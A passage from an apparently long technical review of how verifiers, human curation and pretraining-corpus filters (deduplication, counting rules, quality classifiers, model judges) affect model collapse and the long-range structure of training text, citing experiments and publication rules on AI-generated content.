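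They then trained new networks on up to 10 million generated solutions. Without verification, even the largest set produced a network worse than the original, whereas perfect verification nearly doubled the accuracy. A verifier with a threshold of about 0.65 was enough to match the original network. The verifier kept every correct solution, so at that threshold it let through about 54 percent of the wrong ones. A check that misses many errors can therefore still help a great deal, provided it never rejects correct solutions.

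A model that is better at a task is not necessarily better at selecting other models' outputs. In a news-summary experiment, Feng and colleagues used Llama-3 to select summaries written by Llama-2. Llama-3 was the better summariser, but its selections were about as useful as random ones. Selecting the summaries that were most predictable to Llama-2 worked better. Feng and colleagues suggest that these were easier to learn from, and note that the model was also choosing among new articles, which brought in outside information. They tested only one round of selection, so the experiment does not show whether a model could keep improving this way.

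A verifier also cannot accept an answer that the model never writes. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, therefore add a second source of answers for problems the current model fails to solve. In their theory, this source can be poor, as long as a fixed share β of its answers is correct. The procedure adds these answers without checking them, but its check of the model's own answers must be exact. If the training set gives the second source little total weight, the number of rounds needed to reach an error rate of ε grows roughly as log(1/ε)/β. With β at 10 percent, their bound guarantees 99 percent accuracy after about 74 rounds. The proof assumes a fixed set of problems and a learner that fits its training data perfectly.

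They tested the procedure with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) and short Python programs (MBPP). The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved before training and after five rounds.

| Test | Start | No filter | Filter only | Filter plus second source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, new problems | 21.9 | 15.3 | 37.1 | 44.6 |
| Arithmetic, training problems, one attempt | 21.0 | 13.9 | 49.7 | 57.4 |
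| Arithmetic, training problems, any of 8 attempts | 62.6 | 39.3 | 72.8 | 84.3 |
| Python, new problems | 27.4 | 19.4 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| Python, training problems, one attempt | 22.7 | 22.7 | 62.6 | 69.0 |
| Python, training problems, any of 32 attempts | 69.8 | 39.6 | 69.0 | 84.0 |

With the filter, the score on new arithmetic problems rose 15.2 points instead of falling 6.6, matching the 36.9 percent from training on human-written solutions. On Python training problems, filtering nearly tripled the success rate on a single attempt but did not raise the share of problems that the model could solve in at least one of 32 attempts. Filtering had made the model much more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, while the second source extended the range of problems it could solve.

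In these experiments, the second source was the original Gemma model, with a limited number of attempts concentrated on the unsolved problems. In the version shown in the table, it supplied correct answers whenever it found any, which made it more selective than the theory requires. In a weaker version, half of its answers were wrong, and the learner still solved 43.8 percent of the new arithmetic problems. On new Python problems, the differences between the filtered methods were too small to show that any was better.

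Stricter checking does not always help either. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a regression model whose verifier compares each answer with the truth and accepts it if the error is below a threshold. An answer can pass because the model is already right or because random variation cancels the model's error. Only answers of the second kind correct the model. If the model's answers vary little, a strict verifier mostly selects examples that the model already fits. Moderate randomness therefore improves the result, but too much makes it worse.

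A stricter threshold also leaves fewer examples. In Sheen and Zhou, when retraining updates only some of the model's coefficients, the prediction error falls and then rises as the threshold tightens. When retraining updates all of them, a sufficiently strict verifier shrinks the original error by at least a constant factor in each round. Yi and colleagues found that strictness affects only the speed of convergence, but they fix the number of accepted examples in advance, so a stricter verifier in their model checks more drafts.

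### When selection reduces variety

These verifiers all check for something close to correctness, but people choosing among drafts often just pick the one they like. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four versions of each picture, and the JourneyDB dataset contains the versions users chose to enlarge.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a loop built on such choices. Each item x has a score r(x), and people choose among K items with probabilities proportional to e^r(x). If K is very large and each model reproduces its training data exactly, the frequencies change from one round to the next by

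pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × e^r(x) / average of e^r under pₜ

After t rounds, each item's frequency is proportional to its original frequency times e^(t·r(x)), the same compounding as in the earlier example of the two stories. Each round raises the average of e^r by an amount at least proportional to the variance of e^r, until that variance disappears and only items with the highest score remain.

The end point depends on how many items share the highest score. Ferbach and colleagues prove that those items keep their original proportions relative to one another. A pass mark for proofs therefore preserves the mix of valid proofs, like the yes/no rule in the coin example, whereas a rating for elegance lets the most elegant proofs replace the rest.

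To test the theory, Ferbach and colleagues generated 50,000 small images in each round with a model trained on ten classes of object, and kept 2,500 using a score. When the score was the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes predictably took over within ten rounds. In a second run, the score was the classifier's confidence in whatever class it had chosen. This score wasn't tied to a particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became increasingly uneven.

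Mixing in real images kept the classes roughly balanced while the average score still rose. In the theory, if people choose between two items and their choices make up a third of each training set, the model's divergence from the real data never exceeds 1 bit. The guarantee weakens as the number of options grows. With four options, as in Midjourney, it holds only if the chosen items make up less than a quarter of the training set.

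Outside data can also steer a loop in which people's tastes shift. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* gives an algorithm that chooses which outside data to add, and in what proportion, to reach a desired end point. The paper tests its theory on image models and on GPT-2 with news articles.

A verifier designed for accuracy can also narrow the output if its standard covers only part of what is good. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) consider institutions, such as hospitals, that cannot pool their data, so each judges generated examples against its own records. Their result qualifies the earlier finding that keeping all old data protects against collapse. If a verifier repeatedly selects the examples closest to a fixed target, the spread of the output falls to zero even when the original data stay in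 the training set, because they make up an ever smaller share of it.

In simulations with four kinds of distribution, accumulated data kept 95 to 104 percent of their original spread after 200 rounds without selection. With selection, they kept 1 to 14 percent. Larger samples made little difference, as one would expect if the loss came from a systematic preference rather than drift. In the simulations with several clusters of unequal size, selection also reduced the share of the smallest cluster.

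Qiao and colleagues found the same problem in a language model. They repeatedly retrained Llama-2-7B on its own news summaries, selected by a verifier that had access only to technology articles. On other topics, the resulting models did worse than models trained on randomly selected summaries. The experiment was small, and they do not present it as a general benchmark, but it shows that filtering can produce a worse model than random selection. A verifier trained on short web pages might reject a long argument because it looked unusual. In Qiao and colleagues' image experiments, selection using combined reference data from several institutions, which did not share their raw records, led to better and more varied images than random selection.

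### Evidence about distant links

The arithmetic experiment comes closest to testing whether filtering preserves long-range structure. The last line of a solution depends on the numbers in the problem and on the intermediate steps, so a filter for correct answers favours text with those links. The model also got better at new problems, whose solutions require the same kind of links. But the filter checked only the final answer, which a model can reach through faulty steps, and some of the gain may come from learning how to lay out a solution. A problem and its solution usually fit into a few hundred tokens, far less than the distance between chapters of a novel.

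The model experiments in this section measured accuracy, word overlap, image quality and variety. None measured syntax or how far back the surviving dependencies reached. Liu tracked grammatical features over many rounds, but without a verifier. The evidence that filters can prevent a general decline in performance is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they preserve depth.

A direct test could train a chain of language models on stories accepted by a verifier that checks a distant link, such as whether a story's ending is consistent with its opening. After each round, researchers could track the learner's depth by measuring how much better the new model predicts a fixed set of human texts with their full context than with only the last hundred tokens. They could track the corpus by making the same comparison on the accepted stories with a fixed outside model. A second chain should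 train on the same number of randomly selected stories, since random selection has matched or beaten some verifiers.

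## Which rules decide what is published and trained on?

Outside the laboratory, text is selected twice, first at publication and again when developers' software chooses which copied pages enter a training corpus. A text can pass one stage and fail the other. For example, a mathematics paper can satisfy its referees but fail a corpus filter because it contains too many symbols.

The depth of the surviving text depends mostly on whether a rule's standard stays fixed when the corpus changes and on how long a stretch of text affects the result. A descriptive rule's standard changes with the corpus. Even a fixed standard doesn't help much if it covers only short stretches, as a spelling check does.

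### Proofs, tests, referees and votes

A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic, even when a step depends on assumptions made much earlier. Its standard doesn't depend on what else people publish. Software tests can also catch errors far from the change that caused them, because they run the program, and a change in one file can break a function in another. Their standard stays fixed until someone edits the tests, but they cover only the behaviour that the testers thought of. Neither method checks the surrounding prose, so a program can pass all its tests even if its comments describe something else.

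Open-ended prose usually has no such explicit test, and Riis notes that selecting it may just reinforce readers' and editors' existing preferences.

Referees and editors can read a whole paper or book and notice that the conclusion does not follow from the opening, if they have the time and take care. Their standard changes slowly because they learned it from the literature they now judge. It also includes novelty, so it depends on what others have already published, but it need not preserve the proportions of that literature. A journal is less likely to accept a result that has already appeared many times, whereas a descriptive rule would let the result keep its share.

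Ranking by popularity uses clicks, votes or links instead of the text. These signals reflect only as much of a work as people have read, which may be the whole novel or just the headline. The standard changes with public taste, which depends partly on what the ranking shows people. Small advantages can therefore compound, as in the earlier example of two equally good stories.

### Rules about who wrote the text

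Some venues now have rules about the origin of a text. The English Wikipedia's guideline of November 2025 said that editors should not use language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). In March 2026 the editors adopted a broader rule that prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with a few exceptions (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). ACS's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2. Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own (Adair, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026).

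The new rule depends on whether a model or a person wrote an article, not on how the article is structured or how well it is argued. The rule can still protect depth by reducing the amount of regenerated text. In the earlier calculation with order-2 models, a corpus with equal amounts of fresh and regenerated text settled at a depth gap of 0.19 bits. If a ban removes four fifths of the regenerated text and the amount of fresh text stays the same, the gap settles at 0.59 bits. Removing that much depends on editors recognising regenerated text, since they usually cannot observe who wrote it.

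The stated reason for the ban is that generated text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies. These require neutral writing and reliable sources that readers can check, and they prohibit original research. Checking a source applies a fixed standard and compares the article with material outside it, but it usually covers one claim at a time.

arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, has volunteer moderators who check whether a submission is proper scholarship and relevant to its field. They do not referee it. Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science category has required review articles and position papers to pass peer review at a journal or conference first, according to its notice *Attention Authors* (2025). The news site The Decoder reports that the change followed a flood of such papers, many of them AI-generated. For these two kinds of paper, arXiv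 now relies on referees, who can check a whole argument. Ordinary research papers still need only moderation.

arXiv also penalises authors who submit model output without checking it. CERN Courier (2026) reports that they risk a year's suspension, and that the evidence has to be incontrovertible, such as references to papers that do not exist. After the suspension, their new submissions must pass peer review first, according to The Decoder. A false reference is easy to prove because one line of the paper and a library catalogue are enough. A paper whose conclusion contradicts its methods gives no such proof, so this rule does not protect long-range structure directly.

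### Languages and duplicates

Two pipelines from 2026 show how developers turn a crawl into a corpus. To train Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, Reflection started with 245 billion web pages from Common Crawl and other providers (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Li, Zhou and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan built an English corpus of 2 trillion tokens from 184.9 billion Common Crawl documents (*CuraWeb*, 2026).

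One early step identifies each document's language. Li and colleagues kept documents that a small fastText classifier labelled as English with a confidence above 0.5. fastText represents a text by averaging numerical vectors for its words or short character strings. The trained classifier stays the same from crawl to crawl and can usually identify the language from a few sentences, so this step has little to do with depth.

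Pipelines also remove duplicates. The simplest method computes a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the text changes, and keeps one page per code. This reduced Reflection's collection to 97 billion documents and the CuraWeb collection to 41.4 billion. To find nearly identical pages, developers often use MinHash, which compares small samples of the pages' n-grams to estimate how many n-grams they share. MinHash ignores where in a page an n-gram occurs. Near-duplicates made up 53 percent of the tokens that Reflection had sorted by subject.

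Li and colleagues then compared documents by meaning, using a model that turns each document into a vector. This caught pages built from a common template, such as salary calculators for different states, some in groups of hundreds of thousands. But specialist texts can also look alike because they share terminology. With a simple cutoff, 37.5 percent of the matches at the highest level of similarity were false. They therefore gave each match a weight, such as 8 points for a similarity above 0.99, and removed a document only if its matches added up to more than 10 points, so that one close match was not enough. The false positive rate at the highest level fell to 28 percent.

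Deduplication compares each page with the rest of the crawl, so its standard depends entirely on the corpus. But it reduces how often repeated text appears instead of preserving that frequency, which makes it closer to a novelty rule than a descriptive one.

Removing exact duplicates may also increase the share of regenerated text. Suppose 60 of 100 pages are copies of 20 original texts, three of each, and the other 40 are model-written versions with different wording. Deduplication leaves 20 originals and 40 rewritten pages, so the rewritten share rises from 40 to 67 percent. In Riis's model, copying preserves depth and regeneration by short-window models destroys it, so a filter that removes only copies can make the corpus shallower. Comparing pages by meaning might catch the rewritten versions too.

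### Rules that count words and symbols

The next filters use simple counts. C4, an early web corpus, dropped lines that did not end in punctuation (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, *TBDFILTERING*, 2026). Later pipelines often adopted rules Google DeepMind had developed for its Gopher model and the MassiveWeb corpus. These rules reject pages that are very short or contain too many symbols or repeated lines. One rule requires a few stop words, very common words such as "the" and "of", because keyword lists often lack them.

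The thresholds are fixed numbers, so the standard stays the same. But shuffling all the words on a page would leave most of the counts unchanged. The rules also suit some subjects better than others. A rule that requires 80 percent alphabetic characters removes garbled pages, but it also removes pages full of equations.

Reflection measured this effect by applying the usual MassiveWeb thresholds to the technical web pages in its final training mixture. The rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in mathematics, in code, and in other science and engineering (STEM). The total was about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13 percent of the unique tokens in the mixture. Because these pages had already passed Reflection's own filters, the figures show how much the two sets of rules differ, not how much the MassiveWeb rules would remove from technical pages in general.

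Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. The traditional rules would have kept 33 percent of their documents, while their revised set kept 87 percent. They lowered the minimum length from 50 words to 25 and the minimum share of alphabetic characters from 80 percent to 26. They also dropped five rules, including the one for required words, and let documents on mathematics, science and code skip this stage.

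Proofs and programs contain some of the clearest long-range links in public text, so a counting rule that removes them could reduce a corpus's depth, even though the rule's standard is fixed and unrelated to depth. Neither pipeline measured whether this happens.

Reflection sorted its pages by subject and then chose separate rules for each. The table shows how many trillions of tokens were left after each stage.

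| Domain | Before | After removing near-duplicates | After counting rules | After quality classifiers | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.30 | not used | 35% |
| Code | 2.42 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 19% |
| STEM | 6.91 | 3.99 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 33% |
| Other English | 100.8 | 47.0 | 14.9 | 6.7 | 7% |

Rules against repetition do take longer stretches of text into account. Reflection also trained on scanned documents, and the software that transcribes them sometimes gets stuck in a loop. The company's detector catches these failures by measuring how far a page can be compressed and how long its longest repeated string is. A page that repeats 0011 would almost certainly fail, even though it has a depth gap for an order-2 model. Losing that page would do no harm, but tables and legal forms also repeat themselves. The detector therefore also uses the type of page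 element, and it wrongly flags only 0.06 percent of clean pages.

### Scores from short phrases

Counting rules cannot distinguish a dull page from a good one, so many pipelines also compute a quality score. CCNet, a pipeline from 2019, fits a 5-gram model to Wikipedia and scores web text by its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Low perplexity means that the text resembles Wikipedia, at least over stretches of five tokens. The scoring standard stays fixed as long as the reference model stays the same.

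Such a score cannot distinguish a document from any rearrangement that keeps the same n-grams. Take these two texts:

*Then she opened the letter. Then she read the letter. Then she wept.*

*Then she read the letter. Then she opened the letter. Then she wept.*

The two texts contain the same trigrams, equally often, and both begin with "Then she". An order-3 model therefore gives them the same probability, although in the second text she reads the letter before opening it. An order-4 model can give them different probabilities, because only the first text contains a full stop followed by "Then she read". But longer repeated phrases cause the same problem for that model.

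In long documents, the score barely changes even when some of the n-grams do. Suppose someone shuffles the 20 paragraphs of a 2,000-word article. Only the n-grams that cross one of the 19 paragraph boundaries can change, which is at most 19 of the 1,999 bigrams or 76 of the 1,996 5-grams. The argument may no longer make sense, but at least 96 percent of the 5-grams remain.

DCLM, a widely used open project for building corpora, replaced perplexity with a classifier trained on examples of good and bad text. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), the good examples were instruction data written by language models (requests with helpful answers), and the bad examples were ordinary crawled pages. The good examples also included explanations from a Reddit forum. The classifier uses fastText, so a page scores well if its words and short phrases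 resemble those of a helpful answer, and the order of its paragraphs hardly affects the score.

### Scores from a model judge

For FineWeb-Edu, another open corpus, Meta's language model Llama 3 rated a sample of pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. A much smaller classifier learned to predict these ratings and scored the rest of the crawl, because running Llama 3 on every page would have cost too much. The written instructions to Llama 3 set the standard, and they can stay the same when the crawl changes.

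A judge that gets a whole page can, in principle, detect that the end contradicts the beginning, but a small classifier that gets only part of the page may not be able to. Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Value*, labelled web pages with a language model and then trained a faster classifier that takes at most 512 tokens of each page. Compared with the slower classifier, it lost about 2 percent in accuracy when judging how quickly a page's information goes out of date, and 17 percent when identifying the type of document, which may depend on the whole page.

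Busa-Fekete and colleagues split pages longer than 2,048 tokens into chunks and average the chunks' scores, so the order of the chunks doesn't affect the result. This hardly matters for most of the web, because more than 95 percent of the documents fit into a single chunk, but it does matter for the long documents whose links span the most text.

The CuraWeb pipeline comes closer to a standard for structure. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o label 500,000 documents and trained a small model to predict nine scores, including coherence, completeness and logic. The pipeline removes any document that falls below the threshold for writing, coherence, completeness or safety, however good its other scores are. This stage cut the collection from 34.2 to 23.2 billion documents. But the coherence score correlates at 0.69 with the writing score, so it may partly reflect how fluent the sentences are. Scoring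 documents again with their paragraphs shuffled would show how much the coherence score depends on the order of the argument.

Reflection compared four classifiers with three sets of quality judgments. The first two columns give the chance that a classifier ranks a good page above a bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the rank correlation between the classifier's order and a reference order.

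| Classifier | Ordinary web pages | Small set of difficult cases | Ranking of about 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| fastText with Reflection's labels | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Reflection's own classifier | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The comparison favours Reflection because the same model judge labelled both the training examples for its two classifiers and the ordinary web pages in the test. The low scores of DCLM and FineWeb-Edu mainly show that developers define quality differently. FineWeb-Edu, for example, scores pages for educational value, so a well-written page with little educational value can score low.

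The two lower rows are more informative because their classifiers learned from the same labels. Even fastText predicts the judge's decision on ordinary pages fairly well. Much of what the judge rewards is therefore associated with words and short phrases. The better classifier's advantage may come from using longer context or simply from representing individual sentences better.

The table below sorts the corpus filters by the two questions.

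| Filter | What happens to the standard when the crawl changes | What affects the result |
|---|---|---|
| Language identification | Stays fixed | Words and short character strings |
| Counting rules | Stay fixed if the thresholds do | Totals for the page, mostly without order |
| Repetition rules | Stay fixed if the thresholds do | Repeats across the page |
| Deduplication | Changes with every page added | The exact text, its n-grams or its general meaning |
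| CCNet perplexity | Stays fixed if the reference model does | Five tokens at a time |
| DCLM classifier | Stays fixed unless developers retrain it on a new crawl | Words and short phrases |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | Stays fixed if the judge and its instructions do | As much of the page as the classifier can process |

Unlike a proof checker, none of these filters combines a fixed standard with a reliable check of distant links. Developers apply such checks at other stages. For example, after pretraining, Reflection trained Beam on data whose correctness it could verify.

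### How a fixed score can still move

Developers often retrain a classifier when they have a new crawl. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) use 100,000 good examples per language and label an equal number of pages from the crawl as bad. They assume that a random sample of the web is mainly boilerplate, informal prose or noise. A classifier trained this way learns which features are more common in the good examples than on the web.

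Suppose a style appears in 40 percent of the good examples and 5 percent of the crawl. A classifier using only this feature would best estimate the probability that a page in this style is a good example as 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 0.89. If the style spreads to 40 percent of the crawl, the estimate falls to 0.50 after retraining, although neither the style nor the good examples have changed. Retraining here lowers a style's score as it spreads through the crawl. If developers also update the good examples, the score can instead rise as the style spreads among them.

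A perplexity filter refitted to the latest version of Wikipedia depends on what Wikipedia's editors accept, so their rule on model-written text could affect which pages from other sites enter a corpus.

Model judges can change too. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* reports that Llama 2 scored pages for the filter behind Llama 3's training data. Llama 3 then became the judge for FineWeb-Edu. If each judge learns from text that an earlier one selected, the standard can drift even when the instructions stay the same.

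Which pages are kept depends on the cutoff as well as the quality score. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) keeps the top 10 percent of pages in each language. Reflection divided its English web text into twenty quality tiers and kept the top nine. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pages in one crawl meet a fixed quality threshold, but only 40 of 1,000 do in the next. A rule that keeps the top tenth would still accept 100 pages from the second crawl, including 60 below the threshold.

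A relative cutoff also never stops selecting. A fixed threshold has no further effect on the mix of pages once every page meets it, but a filter that keeps only the top tenth always rejects the rest, however good they are. If later models learn the features that make pages score highly, those features can become more common in every round, as in the preference loops of Ferbach and colleagues.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues filter a crawl by grouping similar pages and having a model judge a sample from each group. If nearly all the sampled pages are good, they keep the whole group, and if nearly all are bad, they discard it. Otherwise they split the group and sample again. This saves a great deal of computation, but an unusual page can be discarded because the pages most similar to it are poor.

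### Useful text in the lower tiers

A single score also doesn't show why a page was rated low. Varshney and colleagues studied a corpus in which an ensemble of three classifiers had sorted pages into 200 tiers. Conventional training mixtures draw mainly on the top tier. The researchers instead labelled 14 million pages by separate properties, including educational level, depth of reasoning and how long the information stays useful.

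The last of these was the most useful. Filtering the second-best group of tiers for timeless content gave better training data for mathematics and coding than the unfiltered top tier. One reason may be that 32 percent of the timeless pages contained intermediate or advanced reasoning, compared with 6 percent of the most time-sensitive pages, which were mostly news.

The classifiers' overall score had therefore placed many pages with substantial reasoning below the usual cutoff. Depth of reasoning differs from depth in Riis's sense, since a difficult argument can fit into one paragraph. Still, a filter that uses this label directly is more likely to keep long arguments than one that combines everything into a single score. However, selecting only timeless pages excludes most news, and selecting pages without ties to a particular culture slightly lowered results on a broad knowledge test, which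 includes law and regional history.

### Do filters favour model-written text?

The share of new pages with AI-generated text may have stopped growing in some places. Visokay and colleagues cite a study of newly published English articles in which this share rose sharply, then stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. They also cite a summer 2025 audit of American newspapers that found detectable AI use in about 9 percent of articles, mostly in small local outlets.

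Model-written text is least common on the sites that other important sites link to. It appeared on 11.6 percent of pages on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5 percent of pages on the least central ones. The difference hardly changed when Visokay and colleagues adjusted for language, page length and type of domain. Editorial rules may explain some of it, but the central group also includes WordPress.org and Wix, so this is weak evidence that such rules work. Whatever the cause, a developer who favours central sites would collect less model-written text.

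The share of such pages in a finished corpus depends on how the filters treat them. Suppose they make up 24 percent of the crawl, as Visokay and colleagues estimated for August 2026. If a filter accepts them at twice the rate of other pages, their share of the corpus rises to 39 percent. If it accepts them at half the rate, their share falls to 14 percent. Even a moderate difference in acceptance rates can have a large effect when filters discard most of the crawl, as Reflection's do with ordinary English pages.

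Quality filters may favour model-written text. DCLM's good examples include answers written by language models, and Turki and colleagues' include about 75,000 conversations with GPT-4 and other synthetic text. A classifier trained on these may learn to treat a chatbot's style as a sign of quality. Perplexity filters could have a similar effect, because they score predictable text higher. Binoculars, one of the two detectors that Visokay and colleagues used, also relies on predictability to recognise machine-written text. But it compares the predictions of two neural networks, while CCNet's perplexity filter uses an n-gram model of Wikipedia, so a page that Binoculars flags won't necessarily score well with CCNet.

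In one test, Sabolčec and colleagues had a language model write encyclopedia-style articles in eight languages and compared the articles' quality scores with those of ordinary web pages, treating the generated articles as the higher-quality group. This is a reasonable way to check whether a classifier can identify encyclopedic prose in a new language. It cannot show whether the classifier scores text higher because a model wrote it, since the two groups differ in genre as well as authorship. A direct test would use the same filter to score human-written and model-written pages of the same kind, on the same subjects and of similar length.

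## Does a model learn more depth from filtered text?

A filter can keep a corpus deep without making the next model deeper, because the model still has to learn the links the filter preserved. Riis covers this learning step in Theorem 3, which applies to any model trained on next-token prediction, including neural networks.

### What next-token training recovers

Training changes a model so as to lower its average loss, the number of bits it needs per token. Suppose that after some context the corpus continues with probabilities q, while the model predicts probabilities p. The average loss in that context is

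H(q) + D(q‖p)

The entropy H(q) belongs to the corpus, so training can only shrink the divergence.

Theorem 3 follows from this. With unlimited text, a model that minimises its loss learns the corpus's next-token probabilities if it can represent them. Otherwise it learns the closest probabilities it can represent, as measured by the divergence. For an n-gram model, minimising the loss is the same as counting. Riis also trained a trigram model and a small neural network on the same filtered text, and both moved towards the same probabilities.

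A learner trained on the filtered text doesn't have to repeat the selection. If an editor has removed every invalid proof, the remaining proofs follow the distribution of valid proofs, and the learner picks up that distribution through ordinary training.

The theorem requires a corpus of many separate texts. For example, a model that always repeats the previous digit writes either all 0s or all 1s, so a single text of any length shows only half of its behaviour. The theorem also describes the best possible fit, which real training may not reach.

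### Learners that need the filter and learners that outgrow it

In the earlier example, the editor accepts only three-digit blocks whose last digit differs from the first. Order-3 learners learn this rule, but order-2 learners cannot represent it, so they need the editor in every generation.

Order-3 learners can even make up for a filter that covers only part of the corpus. Suppose half of each new corpus is accepted blocks and half is unchecked drafts, and the first drafts are coin flips. The table shows the share of drafts that pass and the depth gap of the resulting corpus for an order-2 model.

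| Generation | Order-2 drafts that pass | Depth gap in bits | Order-3 drafts that pass | Depth gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.19 | 50% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.19 | 75% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.19 | 88% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.19 | 94% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.19 | 97% | 0.88 |

If the editor quits after the fifth generation, the order-2 learners' next corpus has no depth, while the order-3 learners' corpus keeps its 0.88 bits of depth, apart from drift. So in the theory, a model learns more depth from filtered text, provided it can represent what the filter selects for.

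### When no filter won

Developers usually filter text to get a better model, not to protect the corpus for later generations. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filtering improves the model when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl pages collected before 2023 and filtered it in five ways. Requiring two common English words kept 50.4 percent of the tokens, limits on repetition kept 45.3 percent, and an English-language filter kept 28.2 percent. The combined rules of RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus, kept 13 percent, and the full DCLM pipeline kept 2.1 percent.

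The study's models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters, and many of them trained on the same text repeatedly. The smallest models did better with most of the filters, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the unfiltered sample did better than those trained on any of the five filtered versions, given enough training. The test texts included FineWeb-Edu, which is heavily filtered, so models trained on raw web pages became better at predicting filtered educational text than models trained on filtered pages.

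The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, and the small amount of text alone might explain its worse result. Mohri and colleagues therefore tested it again with 100 million tokens of filtered text, more than the RefinedWeb rules had left, and the unfiltered sample still did better.

The larger the sample, the more training it takes for unfiltered text to overtake filtered text. With a sample of 670 million tokens, a billion-parameter model needed about one pass before the unfiltered version gave better results than the RefinedWeb version. It needed about three passes with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. For the whole crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs. They expect filtering to remain important as long as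 computing power is the main limit on training.

In one series of experiments, they also deliberately added junk, made by shuffling all the words on each of a set of extra web pages. The 15-million-parameter model got worse with any amount of this text. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with it than without it, even with two shuffled documents for every intact one. With eight shuffled documents for every intact one, it had not caught up by the end of training, but its loss was still falling. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris", and a large enough model can apparently use this information without losing what it has learned about word order.

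### Telling deep text from shallow text

A mixture of the earlier digit texts helps explain the difference. Suppose half the documents in a corpus repeat 0011, starting at a random point in the cycle, and the other half are coin flips. An order-3 learner predicts each digit from the previous two, and every pair of digits is equally common in both kinds of document. It therefore gives the correct next digit of the pattern a probability of 75 percent, which is a loss of 0.42 bits per digit. Without the coin-flip documents, the loss would be zero.

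An order-11 learner uses ten digits. If all ten fit the pattern, the odds are 256 to 1 that the document is not a series of coin flips. The learner then assigns the right continuation a probability of 99.8 percent, for a loss of 0.003 bits. Removing the coin flips would hardly help this learner, though it would help the order-3 learner a great deal.

The models of Mohri and colleagues all had the same window of 1,024 tokens, so in their experiments model size seems to have mattered in the way that window length does here. Mohri and colleagues also prove a similar result for simple linear models that learn several tasks with clearly distinguishable inputs. The tasks interfere only when the model has too little capacity, and it then gets worse at some of them. The model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage on the first token of a document, where it had no earlier text from which to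 recognise a shuffled page.

None of this contradicts Riis. In Riis's descriptive loop, shallow text replaces deep text, and after enough generations nothing deep is left to learn from. Here, the unfiltered sample contained all the text in its filtered versions, so any deep human writing the filters kept was also available without them. No model's output went back into the corpus, and pages from before 2023 contain little model-written text.

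The experiments are evidence against the simpler idea that shallow text in itself makes a learner shallow. A large model can learn from both shallow and deep documents, as long as it can tell them apart. But the experiments don't show that the extra text made the models deeper. Average loss depends mostly on nearby words, and a window of 1,024 tokens is too short to capture any link between chapters.

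Model-written text may be harder to distinguish from human writing than shuffled text is. A generated detective story might resemble human ones for twenty-nine chapters and then leave out the limp from chapter two where it matters. If the earlier chapters contain no sign of this omission, and 40 percent of such stories make it, a learner that reaches the minimum loss also makes it 40 percent of the time. A recognisable machine style would help, because the learner could then treat the two kinds of story differently.

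Mohri and colleagues leave open whether AI-generated pages do harm, but they expect harm from text that looks normal but continues wrongly, such as repeated claims that Copenhagen is the capital of France. In a small check of pages related to exam questions in four subjects, pages that supported the correct answer were at least ten times as common as pages that contradicted it. This is reassuring about facts in the older web, but the check did not measure continuity errors such as forgotten limps.

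### Better scores without a better grasp of good text

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested whether any benefit from filtering at ordinary budgets comes from making the corpus more like good text. They studied classifiers that learn to distinguish a small reference set of good text from a crawl. They trained models with 350 million parameters on the top-scoring part of the crawl, varying both the cutoff and the reference set.

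Stricter filtering generally raised the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, but their loss in predicting the reference text usually fell and then rose again as the cutoff became stricter. For two of the reference sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. Both measures kept improving only in the run that used ARC-Easy itself as the reference set.

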